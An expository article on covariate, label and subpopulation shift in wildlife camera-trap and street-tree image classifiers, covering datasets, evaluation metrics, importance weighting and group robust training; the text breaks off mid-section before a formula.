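# Covariate shift, subpopulation shift and long-tailed labels in image classifiers used in the field

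## How training images and field images can differ

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the species of an animal or the genus of a tree. Developers train it by giving a neural network many correctly labelled pictures and adjusting the network until its answers match the labels. In deployment, ecologists or city authorities run the classifier on new pictures from a particular place and period. Standard training methods assume that these pictures follow the same statistics as the training pictures. When they don't, the mismatch is called dataset shift. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines it as any case where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and use.

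Suppose a wildlife team trains a classifier on photographs from automatic cameras in one valley, then moves a camera to the next valley, and the error rate goes up. At least three separate problems could explain the increase. The new site may have pale rock and frost where the old sites had dark forest, so the classifier misses deer that it would have recognised among trees. The camera may now stand on a trail that deer use after dark. The classifier was always weak on deer at night, but night pictures of deer made up a tenth of the old photographs and make up most of the new ones. Or badgers may live in the new valley, and the training collection had only a dozen badger pictures out of fifty thousand.

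A long-tailed label distribution, in which a few classes hold most of the examples and many classes hold very few, is a property of one dataset, while a shift is a difference between two datasets. If a camera is moved to a new valley where badgers are exactly as rare as in the training collection, their frequency has not shifted, but the classifier will still do badly on them because it was trained on so few pictures of badgers.

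### Two ways to write the same distribution

Training data consist of pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y its correct label. Behind them stands a joint distribution $P(x, y)$, the probability of meeting that image with that label. From the pairs the classifier learns an estimate of $P(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the image. The joint distribution factors in two ways, both exact:

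$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y|x) = P(y)\,P(x|y)$$

The joint distribution of images and labels can be factorised in two ways. The first starts with the distribution of images and then gives the probability of each label for a given image. The second starts with the frequency of each species, called the class prior, and then gives the distribution of images for that species. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) matches the factorisations to the direction of cause. Fraud detection suits the first because a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, while diagnosis suits the second because a disease produces its symptoms. Wildlife photographs are more like diagnosis, since the animal determines what the picture looks like, but both factorisations are useful for describing what goes wrong.

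In covariate shift, the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes, but the probability of each label given an image, $P(y|x)$, does not. For example, almost none of the pictures from the training valley are frosty, while most of those from the field valley are, yet a zoologist would give any frosty picture the same label in either valley. The classifier still fails on these pictures because it learned its estimate of $P(y|x)$ from very few frosty examples.

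Label shift is a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x|y)$ stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use medical diagnosis as the motivating example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. A wildlife example is a valley where elk outnumber deer but each species looks the same as in the training images. Suppose deer and elk are equally likely to produce a picture of a blurred brown flank at dusk. The chance that the picture shows an elk is 50% where the two species are equally common and 90% where elk are nine times as common. Label shift therefore changes the best answer for an ambiguous picture, which cannot happen under covariate shift because $P(y|x)$ is fixed by definition. If every picture were unmistakable, a change in class frequencies would be both label shift and covariate shift.

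The remaining factor, $P(x|y)$, changes when images of the same class look different in the new place. Beery, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this appearance shift in *The Auto Arborist Dataset*. Their example is street trees, which are more often leafless in photographs from Edmonton than in photographs from Los Angeles. The frosty slope is another example, since pictures of deer there differ from pictures of deer in the forest. Covariate shift and appearance shift can therefore describe the same event using different factorisations.

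Real shifts tend to change several factors together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) set aside the case where both factors of a factorisation change, because they considered it rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. It seems doubtful that this case is rarer for field cameras. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note that illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of animals vary drastically from one camera to the next. However, *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), which studies a combination of covariate and label shift, points out that nobody can meaningfully predict the labels in the new data without some assumption about the shift.

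Deer at night call for a different description. Divide the images into groups, where a group is a subset defined by a class, by some attribute such as time of day, or by both. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of images and labels within group g. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write training and deployment as mixtures of the same groups with different weights:

$$P_{train} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g \qquad P_{deploy} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

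Subpopulation shift means that the group weights change while each group's distribution $P_g$ stays the same. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of deer in daytime pictures and 60% in night-time pictures. If 90% of the deer pictures are taken in daytime, its accuracy on deer is 91.5%. If only 40% are taken in daytime on the new trail, its accuracy there drops to 74%, though neither the classifier nor the look of either group has changed.

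Koh and colleagues use the same notation with domains in place of groups. A domain is a source of images with its own statistics, such as one camera or one city, so a new camera is a domain with a training weight of zero. They treat this case as a separate problem, domain generalisation, but acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when a domain was present in training at a very low frequency.

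### How cameras and censuses produce images

A camera trap is a heat- or motion-activated camera that ecologists fix in one place and leave unattended. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes cameras that take one to five frames per trigger, at about one frame per second. Many frames are empty because wind or hot air rising from the ground also triggers the cameras, and animals wander out of view before a burst ends. A biologist changes the batteries and memory card about once a month, and experts then sort the pictures by hand.

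Images collected this way have backgrounds that hardly change for months, apart from light, weather and vegetation. Frames within a burst are nearly identical, so a thousand images may record only a few hundred visits. Since no photographer chooses the subjects, class counts reflect the local animals. In the data of Beery, Van Horn and Perona, the distribution of species is long-tailed at every location, with a different mix at each. Koh and colleagues note that some ecologists give a whole burst one label, so some empty frames are labelled as containing an animal.

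Many cities publish a tree census, which lists trees with their GPS positions and their genus or species. A recent one in Los Angeles took 18 months and cost $2 million. To build a dataset of street-tree images, Beery, Wu and colleagues took the census records of 23 cities and searched for street-level photographs of each tree, taken from 2 to 10 metres away, in 2018 or later, with the base of the tree near the middle of the frame. They discarded photographs that showed people and those in which software found too few tree pixels, since the tree might have died or been felled. This reduced roughly 5 million records to 2.6 million trees. Some errors remain because positions are usually accurate only to within about 3 metres, some trees have gone since the census, and a neighbour's unlisted tree may stand in the background.

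### The main datasets

Caltech Camera Traps-20 (CCT-20) has 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, each labelled with one of 15 animal classes or as empty. Beery and colleagues kept to one region so that the species would stay much the same while the backgrounds changed. The training images come from ten locations, and the test images from unfamiliar places come from nine others. The remaining location is used for validation, the checks that developers make while choosing a model.

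iWildCam is a series of competition datasets, one a year from 2018 to 2021, which Beery (2023), in *Where the Wild Things Are*, brings together. The version in WILDS has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 labels; one of these is "empty" and covers about a third of the images. Koh and colleagues assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing.

Auto Arborist covers 2.6 million trees of 344 genera in 23 cities of the United States and Canada, with one aerial image and up to three street-level photographs of each tree. Its labels are long-tailed, with 29 genera having at least 20,000 examples each and 165 having fewer than 100. The dataset splits each city into training and test areas, usually by latitude or longitude, and leaves one city in each of three regions out of the regional and full training sets.

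### Why test images must come from new places

Machine-learning practitioners often split a collection into training and test images at random. With camera traps, this puts frames from the same burst in both sets, so a network that has memorised one frame will classify the next correctly. Keeping bursts together removes the worst of the problem, but the same backgrounds still appear in both sets. Each camera also tends to photograph particular species, so a network can score well by associating a certain clearing with bobcats, which does not help at another camera. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, a study of British camera traps, cites an earlier experiment on Canadian park images in which the best model was 95.6% accurate at its training locations and 68.7% accurate at unseen ones.

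Keeping training and test images separate takes work. Fergus linked images that shared a capture identifier or looked nearly identical, and put each linked group entirely in either the training set or the held-out set. Even so, 16–18% of the held-out images shared a camera framing with a training image. Fergus also sought an independent test set from MammalWeb, a citizen-science archive, but 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate images were exact copies of files in the study's own archive, most of them in the training set. Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy, and also reported results on a stricter set of 1,850 images from contributors whose pictures did not overlap with the study's archive.

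A second test at familiar cameras is still useful, because the gap between the two scores shows how much performance drops when the location changes. For this test, CCT-20 uses images from the same ten locations as the training set, with even-numbered days for training and odd-numbered days for testing. Beery and colleagues alternated the days because splitting the images at a single date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and animals to the comparison.

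A team that plans to run one camera for years needs to know how its model will handle that seasonal change, but not how it would perform at other sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the images from each of 546 cameras into intervals of about a month or more. They train on everything up to one interval and test on the next, so the test images should differ from the training images in the same way that images taken during deployment will.

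### Four scores for one set of answers

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of test images. The made-up counts below show a classifier's answers on 1,000 images of three species, with the deer images split into day and night.

| True group | Images | Called deer | Called fox | Called badger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, day | 800 | 780 | 10 | 10 |
| Deer, night | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
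| Fox | 80 | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| Badger | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier labels correctly, here 902 out of 1,000, or 90.2%. A program that labeled every image "deer" would score 90.0%.

The recall of a class is the share of its images that the classifier recognises, here 91.1% for deer, 80% for fox and 90% for badger. Class-averaged recall, also called balanced accuracy, is the unweighted average of these figures, 87.0%. The program that always answers "deer" gets only 33.3%.

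False alarms do not affect recall, but they lower precision. Of the 58 images that the classifier called badger, only 18 show one, so its precision on badgers is 31.0%. The F1 score of a class combines precision P and recall R as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores over classes. The scores here are 94.4% for deer, 69.6% for fox and 46.2% for badger, so macro F1 is 70.0%. Koh and colleagues use it as the main score for iWildCam because endangered species are rare by definition and often the most important to monitor. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that a second formula is also called macro F1. It averages precision and recall over classes and then combines the two averages. This formula gives 73.4% here, and the two can differ by as much as 50 points in extreme cases.

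Authors often justify macro F1 by saying that their classes are imbalanced, as the quotations gathered in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) illustrate. Imbalance is a reason to average over classes, but class-averaged recall also does that, and unlike macro F1 it isn't sensitive to class frequencies. If the table had 900 badgers instead of 20, and the classifier still recognised 90% of them and made its mistakes in the same proportions, recall would stay the same for every class. Badger precision would rise from 31% to 95%, because the 40 deer mistaken for badgers would now be counted alongside 810 correctly identified badgers, and macro F1 would rise from 70% to 84%. Label shift alone can therefore make macro F1 differ between two sites.

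Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. In the table that group is deer at night, at 40%, a failure that is not visible in the 91.1% recall for deer. Under subpopulation shift the proportions of the groups change, but accuracy under any mixture of these four groups is a weighted average of their four accuracies, so it cannot fall below 40%. For the same reason, as Yang and colleagues note, preparing for the worst possible mixture is equivalent to minimising the error on the worst group. The 40% limit holds only for groups that were listed in advance and whose images still look the same, so it does not cover a frosty slope that no camera had photographed before. Worst-group accuracy is also unreliable when a group is small. A single badger image classified differently changes the badger score by five points, and in Fergus's main test set all three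 red squirrel images came from one sequence.

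## Covariate shift: familiar classes in unfamiliar surroundings

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes but $P(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. "Covariate" is the statistical term for an input, here the image. Suppose a team's old cameras mostly face grassland and its new ones mostly face forest, with the same species around all of them. The classifier now receives far more forest images, so its average error moves towards its error on those images.

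### Weighting the training images

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out a correction for this situation, with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind. Some training examples count more than others, so that the training set as a whole stands in for the deployment. Let $\ell(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability on image x. Ordinary training makes the average loss small on the training images, but the team wants it small in deployment. The deployment average is

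$$\begin{aligned} E_{deploy}[\ell] &= \sum_{x,y} P_{deploy}(x)\,P(y|x)\,\ell(x,y) \\ &= \sum_{x,y} P_{train}(x)\,P(y|x)\,\frac{P_{deploy}(x)}{P_{train}(x)}\,\ell(x,y) \\ &= E_{train}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)] \end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from the first by multiplying and dividing by $P_{train}(x)$. The third line rewrites this sum as an average over training images, each weighted by its importance weight $w(x) = P_{deploy}(x)/P_{train}(x)$. $P(y|x)$ cancels out of the weight because it is the same in both distributions, so the team can estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment images.

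Suppose the background is grassland in 80% of the training pictures and forest in 20%, and these proportions are reversed in deployment. Suppose also that pictures of each background look the same in training and deployment, and that the classifier has the error rates in the last column.

| Background | Share in training | Share in deployment | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 5% |
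| Forest | 20% | 80% | 4 | 30% |

The plain average error is 10% on the training distribution and 25% in deployment. Weighting the training distribution gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30%, which is also 25%.

This correction has a price. Of 1,000 training images, the 200 forest images now carry four-fifths of the total weight, so chance peculiarities in those 200 have a large influence. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

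$$n_{eff} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.25^2 + 200 \times 4^2} \approx 308$$

If the loss varies by the same amount in both backgrounds, the weighted average over 1,000 images is about as precise as a plain average over 308 images from the deployment. With only 10 forest images among the 1,000, the forest weight would be 80 and the effective sample size would be about 16.

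If the training set had no forest images, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, state the general condition: any set of inputs that can occur in deployment must also have some chance of occurring in training. If a team's new cameras face snow and its old ones never did, it has no snow pictures to weight. It can still weight its grassland and forest pictures, but the weighted average leaves out the error on snow.

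The weights are also hard to estimate. In the example, we could count two kinds of background, but $P(x)$ is a distribution over whole images, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers. Estimating the two distributions separately and dividing works poorly with many dimensions, so *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) estimates the ratio directly. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes weights on a learned summary of the input with far fewer dimensions. Its theory includes a penalty for correcting too much, since weighting for differences that are irrelevant to the label increases the error.

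### When a model needs no weights

Importance weights matter most when a model cannot fit every background well at once. For example, a very simple model might separate a pale species from a dark one with a single brightness threshold. The best threshold is higher for bright grassland pictures than for shaded forest ones. Training mostly on grassland puts the threshold near the best value for grassland, and importance weights move it towards the best value for forest. A model that can set a separate threshold for each background can fit both, because it can learn the forest threshold from the forest pictures, whatever their share of the collection.

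Shimodaira proved that, for large samples, the best weights depend on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true $P(y|x)$. The best weights are the ratio $w(x)$ if the model is misspecified, and equal for every example if it is not. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie in between, and one way to get them is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1.

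The case for equal weights has a short proof, which Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, sets out. Let the loss be $-\log q(y|x)$, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For any single image x, the expected loss of the classifier exceeds the expected loss of the true $P(y|x)$ by

$$\sum_y P(y|x) \log \frac{P(y|x)}{q(y|x)} \geq 0$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when q equals the true probabilities. Since the true probabilities are best for each image separately, they remain best however often each image occurs. A perfectly flexible classifier with unlimited training data would therefore need no correction, as long as every kind of deployment image also occurred in training.

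Real collections are finite. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that ordinary unweighted training is still the best available method in this setting, up to a constant factor, if the model can express the truth. Its excess loss in deployment is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}$$

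for n training examples. Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for training and deployment, which measure how much a typical example from each distribution reveals about the model's parameters. The trace is large when deployment depends on parameters that the training images reveal little about, such as those for recognising deer against bare rock. So the best available method can still do badly.

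Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are flexible enough to count as approximately well specified, but their main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is not true of deep networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues add that flexible models can be misspecified too, for instance when the model produces only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. They studied kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple and very flexible models. Without weights, it converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which may not be the best one for deployment. They also found that capping the largest weights can speed up learning if the cap is well chosen.

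### Is a new background really covariate shift?

The animal causes the picture, so a new background is naturally described as appearance shift, a change in $P(x|y)$. It can also be covariate shift, depending on whether the background carries information about the species.

Split the picture into the animal's pixels a and the background b, and suppose that, once the species is known, the animal looks the same against any background. Bayes' rule then gives

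$$P(y|a,b) = \frac{P(y)\,P(a|y)\,P(b|y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,P(a|y')\,P(b|y')}$$

If all species appear against the different backgrounds in the same proportions, then $P(b|y)$ equals $P(b)$ and cancels. Moving to a more forested valley then changes what pictures of each species look like but not the correct label for any picture, so the move is both a covariate shift and an appearance shift.

Suppose that coyotes and bobcats are equally common, and that 90% of coyote pictures but 10% of bobcat pictures show grassland. A blurred animal that could be either is a coyote with 90% probability if it is on grass. In the next valley the habits of the two species are reversed, and the same picture shows a coyote with 10% probability. This is appearance shift without covariate shift, because $P(y|x)$ has changed. Importance weights don't correct it, because blurred animals on grass are equally frequent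 in both valleys, so the weight of this picture is 1.

The same can happen with street trees. If only one of two genera loses its leaves in a mild city, a bare crown identifies it there. In a colder city where both are bare in winter, a bare crown no longer distinguishes them.

If a picture is sharp, a zoologist can recognise a coyote wherever it stands. The background is then irrelevant to the correct label, and covariate shift is an accurate description even though the animal caused the image. A network may rely on the background anyway. In an example from Beery and colleagues, a commercial recognition service labelled a cow correctly on an Alpine pasture but missed cows or classified them poorly on a beach.

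### The Caltech experiment of 2018

Beery and colleagues at Caltech measured the effect of new surroundings using CCT-20, which has ten familiar and nine new test locations. They started with Inception-v3, a standard image network of the time, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then trained it further on 13,553 camera-trap images. In one version the network received the whole image, and in another only the animal, cropped to a box that paid workers had drawn.

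| Test condition | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Whole image, most confident frame of each burst | 17.70% | 34.53% |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped animal, most confident frame of each burst | 7.06% | 15.77% |

The error more than doubled at new locations, with or without cropping. These figures exclude empty frames. With empty frames included, the whole-image errors were 20.83% at familiar locations and 41.08% at new ones, so separating animals from empty scenes was not the main difficulty.

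Label shift was another possible explanation, since each camera photographs its own mix of species. The researchers found similar overall species frequencies in the two test sets and concluded that class frequencies probably did not account for the loss. That check pools nine or ten cameras, so it could miss differences that cancel out between them. It also doesn't show whether particular species appeared against different backgrounds in the two sets, so it can't distinguish covariate shift from the coyote-and-bobcat case.

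Adding training pictures from the same places was an inefficient way to reduce error at new locations. The researchers fitted lines to the error on each class against its number of training examples. A class needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error at new locations that it reached with 500 at familiar ones. The lines fit the points loosely, with an average r² of 0.26, so the factor of 20 is a rough figure. The network also assigned high confidence to some wrong labels. In one burst at a new location, it labelled a bobcat as a domestic cat in all three frames, with an average confidence of 0.82.

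### Unseen sites in 2026

*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) repeated the comparison on CCT-20 with seven newer models and automatically cropped animals. The best was WildCLIP, a wildlife-tuned version of CLIP, which is a foundation model trained to match images with text. WildCLIP's error was 8.3% at familiar locations and 15.5% at new ones. Its error at new locations was about a fifth lower than that of the 2018 network on cropped animals, but its error at familiar locations was no lower. The comparison with the 2018 network is approximate because the newer test includes only images in which a detector found an animal.

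All seven models lost between 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy at new locations. They all use the same mid-sized image network, so the results may understate what larger models could do in 2026.

A larger collection produced similar accuracy on a harder list of species. In *DeepForestVisionV2*, Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2027) trained a classifier on about 1.5 million photographs and 243,000 videos to distinguish 61 kinds of animal in African tropical forests. On cropped photographs from cameras kept out of training, it reached 86% accuracy and 81% class-averaged recall. They also used these photographs to choose which version of the network to keep, so the scores are slightly optimistic. They report no matching scores for familiar cameras, so the size of the drop is unknown.

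The researchers also tested the model on later videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda. Accuracy was 89% in the forest interior, 86% at the park edge and 72% on riverbanks. Riverbanks have open views, but they also have more birds and semi-aquatic animals, so the low score is not due to background alone. The project that recorded the test videos had also supplied 165,942 of the training videos, so the 89% is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be in a forest where no partner had worked before.

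### Why weights lose their effect in large networks

The effect of importance weighting, a seemingly obvious remedy where old and new backgrounds overlap, can disappear as a deep network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the networks classified as dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The researchers took a majority vote over nine random starting points for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a test picture. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

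The reason lies in what happens once a network classifies every training image correctly. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the logit of the correct class is ahead. For a large margin, the usual cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight w changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 4 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by ln 4, about 1.4. The network can always lower its loss by making all the margins larger, so they keep growing, and a fixed reduction of 1.4 matters less and less.

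Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, weighted and unweighted training of a linear classifier both end at the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Making an example count four times is like adding three copies of it, and copies don't move that boundary. The weights affect only the speed of training. The remaining difference from the final boundary shrinks at least as fast as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, which can be very slow. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights also affect where the boundary ends up.

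Ordinary training often stops long before the effect of the weights has gone. Byrd and Lipton found that BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes through the data, needed more than 100 passes to settle under extreme weights. The influence of a weight then depends on when training stops. It also depends on L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which restored part of the effect by keeping the margins from growing freely. Byrd and Lipton objected that nobody knows how to choose a penalty that produces the intended weighting. Removing images from one class had a lasting effect, unlike giving them lower weights.

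Changing the weights during training does not avoid the problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers any method that repeatedly reweights the training examples, including methods that give more weight to examples the model currently gets wrong. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. With a squared-error loss, only one such combination fits all the data exactly, so every weighting scheme that reaches a perfect fit ends at the same model. The paper extends this result to very wide neural networks. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data.

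Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* by replacing the exponential tail of the loss with a polynomial one, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. With a weight of 4, the loss becomes 4/m, the same as for an unweighted example with a quarter of the margin. Because the weight's effect is now proportional to the margin, it doesn't fade as the margins grow. In tests with rare classes and rare groups, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. In their theory, if one class was ten times as common as the other, the best weight for the rare class was around 1,000, far above the standard ratio of 10.

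Nearly all the experiments in this debate weight examples by class or group, which later sections cover, rather than by the ratio of image probabilities. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) tested covariate shift with small image networks and found little difference in accuracy, but suggests that its data may have been unsuitable for the question. The case against weighting for covariate shift in deep networks therefore rests mostly on theory and on analogy with class weights. Weighting cannot help with backgrounds that are missing from training, because changing the loss function does not add the missing images.

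### What helps instead

The evidence is clearest for cropping. In the Caltech experiment, it roughly halved the error at both familiar and new locations by removing most of the background before classification. The error at new locations was still 2.4 times the error at familiar ones, compared with 2.2 times without cropping, probably because a crop still contains the site's lighting, camera angle and blur.

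In practice, a detector has to draw the boxes. Detection transferred to new locations better than species identification did. The Caltech detectors' mean average precision fell from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones, and hardly at all when the researchers used the most confident frame of each burst. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) built on this result by using one general detector for all projects and a separate species classifier for each. The team ran the detector on 4.8 million images from Idaho. It performed very well on snow scenes, although its camera-trap training images included none, but it also mistook branches and rocks for animals. Because rocks don't move, the team could remove many of these false alarms by discarding detections that recurred in the same position. Later versions of the detector, called MegaDetector,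 produced the crops for WildIng and DeepForestVisionV2.

More training locations should help by making it less likely that a background is new, but a few are not enough. When Beery and colleagues varied the number of training locations from one to ten, accuracy at new locations stopped improving after two. They expected the gap in accuracy between familiar and new locations to narrow only with many more than ten. Adding images from the same locations also helped little. Using all the available images from each location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. DeepForestVisionV2 drew on more than 60 sites, but its developers did not train a version on fewer sites, so we can't tell from their results how much the variety contributed.

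Augmentation means altering training pictures randomly, for example by flipping them or changing their colours, to give the network more varied examples. It can imitate a darker evening or a different camera sensor, but changing colours can't turn a meadow into a rock face. The Caltech network was trained with random crops, flips and colour distortion, and its error still doubled. Magaldi and colleagues added blur and random conversion to greyscale, again without a comparison to isolate the benefit.

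The benefit of broader pre-training depends on the training that follows it. At the new CCT-20 locations, Santamaria and colleagues got 67.2% accuracy by training a single layer on top of an unchanged CLIP, which is worse than the 80.4% of the 2018 network on cropped animals. WildCLIP, which adjusts CLIP's whole image network, reached 84.5%. Pre-training on biological images did not guarantee high accuracy either. BioCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on images of plants, animals and fungi, reached only 63.5% with a small trainable add-on called an adapter.

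Fine-tuning on the wrong region can undo some of the benefit of pre-training. Santamaria and colleagues also trained models on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection from the African savanna, and tested them on CCT-20. CLIP with an adapter scored 84.8% on African test images and 16.2% at the nine American test locations. Unmodified CLIP, used zero-shot, scored 34.7% at the American locations, so training on African images more than halved its accuracy there. This test is harder than pure covariate shift because the species lists differ as well as the surroundings.

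WildIng is meant to make recognition less dependent on surroundings by using text descriptions. ChatGPT writes short descriptions of each species, and a second model, LLaVA, describes the animal in the picture. WildIng compares the species descriptions with both the picture and LLaVA's description, averages the two similarities and chooses the species with the highest score. After training on African data, it reached 40.0% accuracy at the nine American locations, about the same as the best version of WildCLIP. A version that compared only the picture with simple text labels reached 37.2%, so the extra descriptions added about three points. When the researchers replaced ChatGPT with one of three other language models, accuracy fell to between 20% and 23%. The descriptions of a species may apply on any continent, but the method is evidently very sensitive to which language model writes them.

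## Subpopulation shift: known kinds of image in new proportions

Subpopulation shift changes only the proportions of familiar groups of images. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of daytime pictures and 25% of night pictures. At a site where 90% of the pictures are taken during the day, its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If the team moves the camera to a trail where half the pictures are taken at night, the error rises to 15%, although the model and the kinds of pictures within each group are unchanged.

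### Why the worst mixture is the worst group

Write $R_g$ for the classifier's error on group g. As before, $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the group's shares of the training and deployment images. The total error in deployment is the average of the group errors weighted by $\beta_g$, and subtracting the error on new images in the old proportions gives the effect of the shift:

$$R_{deploy} = \sum_g \beta_g R_g \qquad R_{deploy} - R_{old} = \sum_g (\beta_g - \alpha_g)\,R_g$$

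With two groups, the difference is the rise in the share of night pictures times the gap between the two error rates. In the example, this is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, the difference between 7% and 15%. A classifier with the same error rate on every group keeps that overall error rate whatever the new proportions. This may explain a result from WILDS. Koh and colleagues examined object recognition across locations in BDD100K, a collection of driving images, and found no drop in performance.

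If the team knows the new proportions, it can use $\beta_g/\alpha_g$ as the importance weight of each training image from group g, as in the example of grassland and forest. Often nobody knows the new proportions in advance. The team can then prepare for the worst ones. Since the shares add up to 1,

$$\sum_g \beta_g R_g \leq \max_g R_g \sum_g \beta_g = \max_g R_g$$

and a deployment made up entirely of the worst group reaches this limit. The highest error over all possible proportions is therefore the error on the worst group, and a classifier that minimises one also minimises the other. In the example, it is 25%. A second classifier with a 10% error on both groups would be better by this standard, although it would do worse at the old site, where the first one had an error of 7%. The second is the better choice wherever more than a quarter of the pictures come from the night.

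Whether a change counts as subpopulation shift depends on how the team defines the groups. Suppose foxes become more common at night while deer do not. If the only groups are day and night, the night group itself has changed, and the mixture formula no longer applies. Only the proportions have changed if the team uses groups such as "fox at night" and "deer at night". Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) treat the two cases as separate kinds of shift in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a software library for testing text classifiers, because they define groups only by the source of the data. When each group is a whole class, subpopulation shift is the same as label shift.

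### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues sort subpopulation shifts into four types, using a decomposition of the probability that a classifier tries to estimate. They describe an image by its core features c, which show the species under any conditions, and an attribute a, such as the time of day. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y|c,a) = \frac{P(c|y)}{P(c)} \cdot \frac{P(a|y,c)}{P(a|c)} \cdot P(y)$$

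The first factor measures how strongly the animal's own features indicate species y, and Yang and colleagues assume it stays fixed. The second measures how much the attribute adds to that evidence, and the third is the class prior.

In a spurious correlation, an attribute accompanies a class in training but not in deployment. Suppose that deer and foxes are equally common in the training set, and that 10% of deer pictures and 50% of fox pictures were taken at night, which is 30% overall. The animal in a blurred night picture could equally be either species. The middle factor for fox is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, so the probability of a fox is 1.67 × 0.5, or about 83%. At a site where both species are equally active at night, the correct probability is 50%.

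Class imbalance works through the last factor, which favours common species. In attribute imbalance, one attribute is rare in training for every class, as when the team has few night pictures of any animal. Yang and colleagues argue that this also biases the middle factor. But if night pictures are equally rare for every species, $P(a|y,c)$ equals $P(a|c)$, so the true value of the factor is 1 and it favours no species at night. The harm more likely arises because the network has few pictures from which to learn what animals look like in the dark.

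The last type, which the paper calls attribute generalisation, covers attributes that never occur in training, such as snow when a team's cameras have never recorded any. Weighting cannot help here because the training set has no images from that group to weight. Real collections often combine several of these types.

### Training for the worst group

The simplest remedy is to give every group the same total weight, either by weighting each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group or by sampling equally often from each group during training. Error rates can still differ between groups because some are harder to classify. Night images, for example, may need more than half the total weight before the network classifies them as accurately as daytime images.

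Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a version that works with large networks. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. It raises the weight of groups with a high loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the network using the weighted loss. In simplified form, the weight update is

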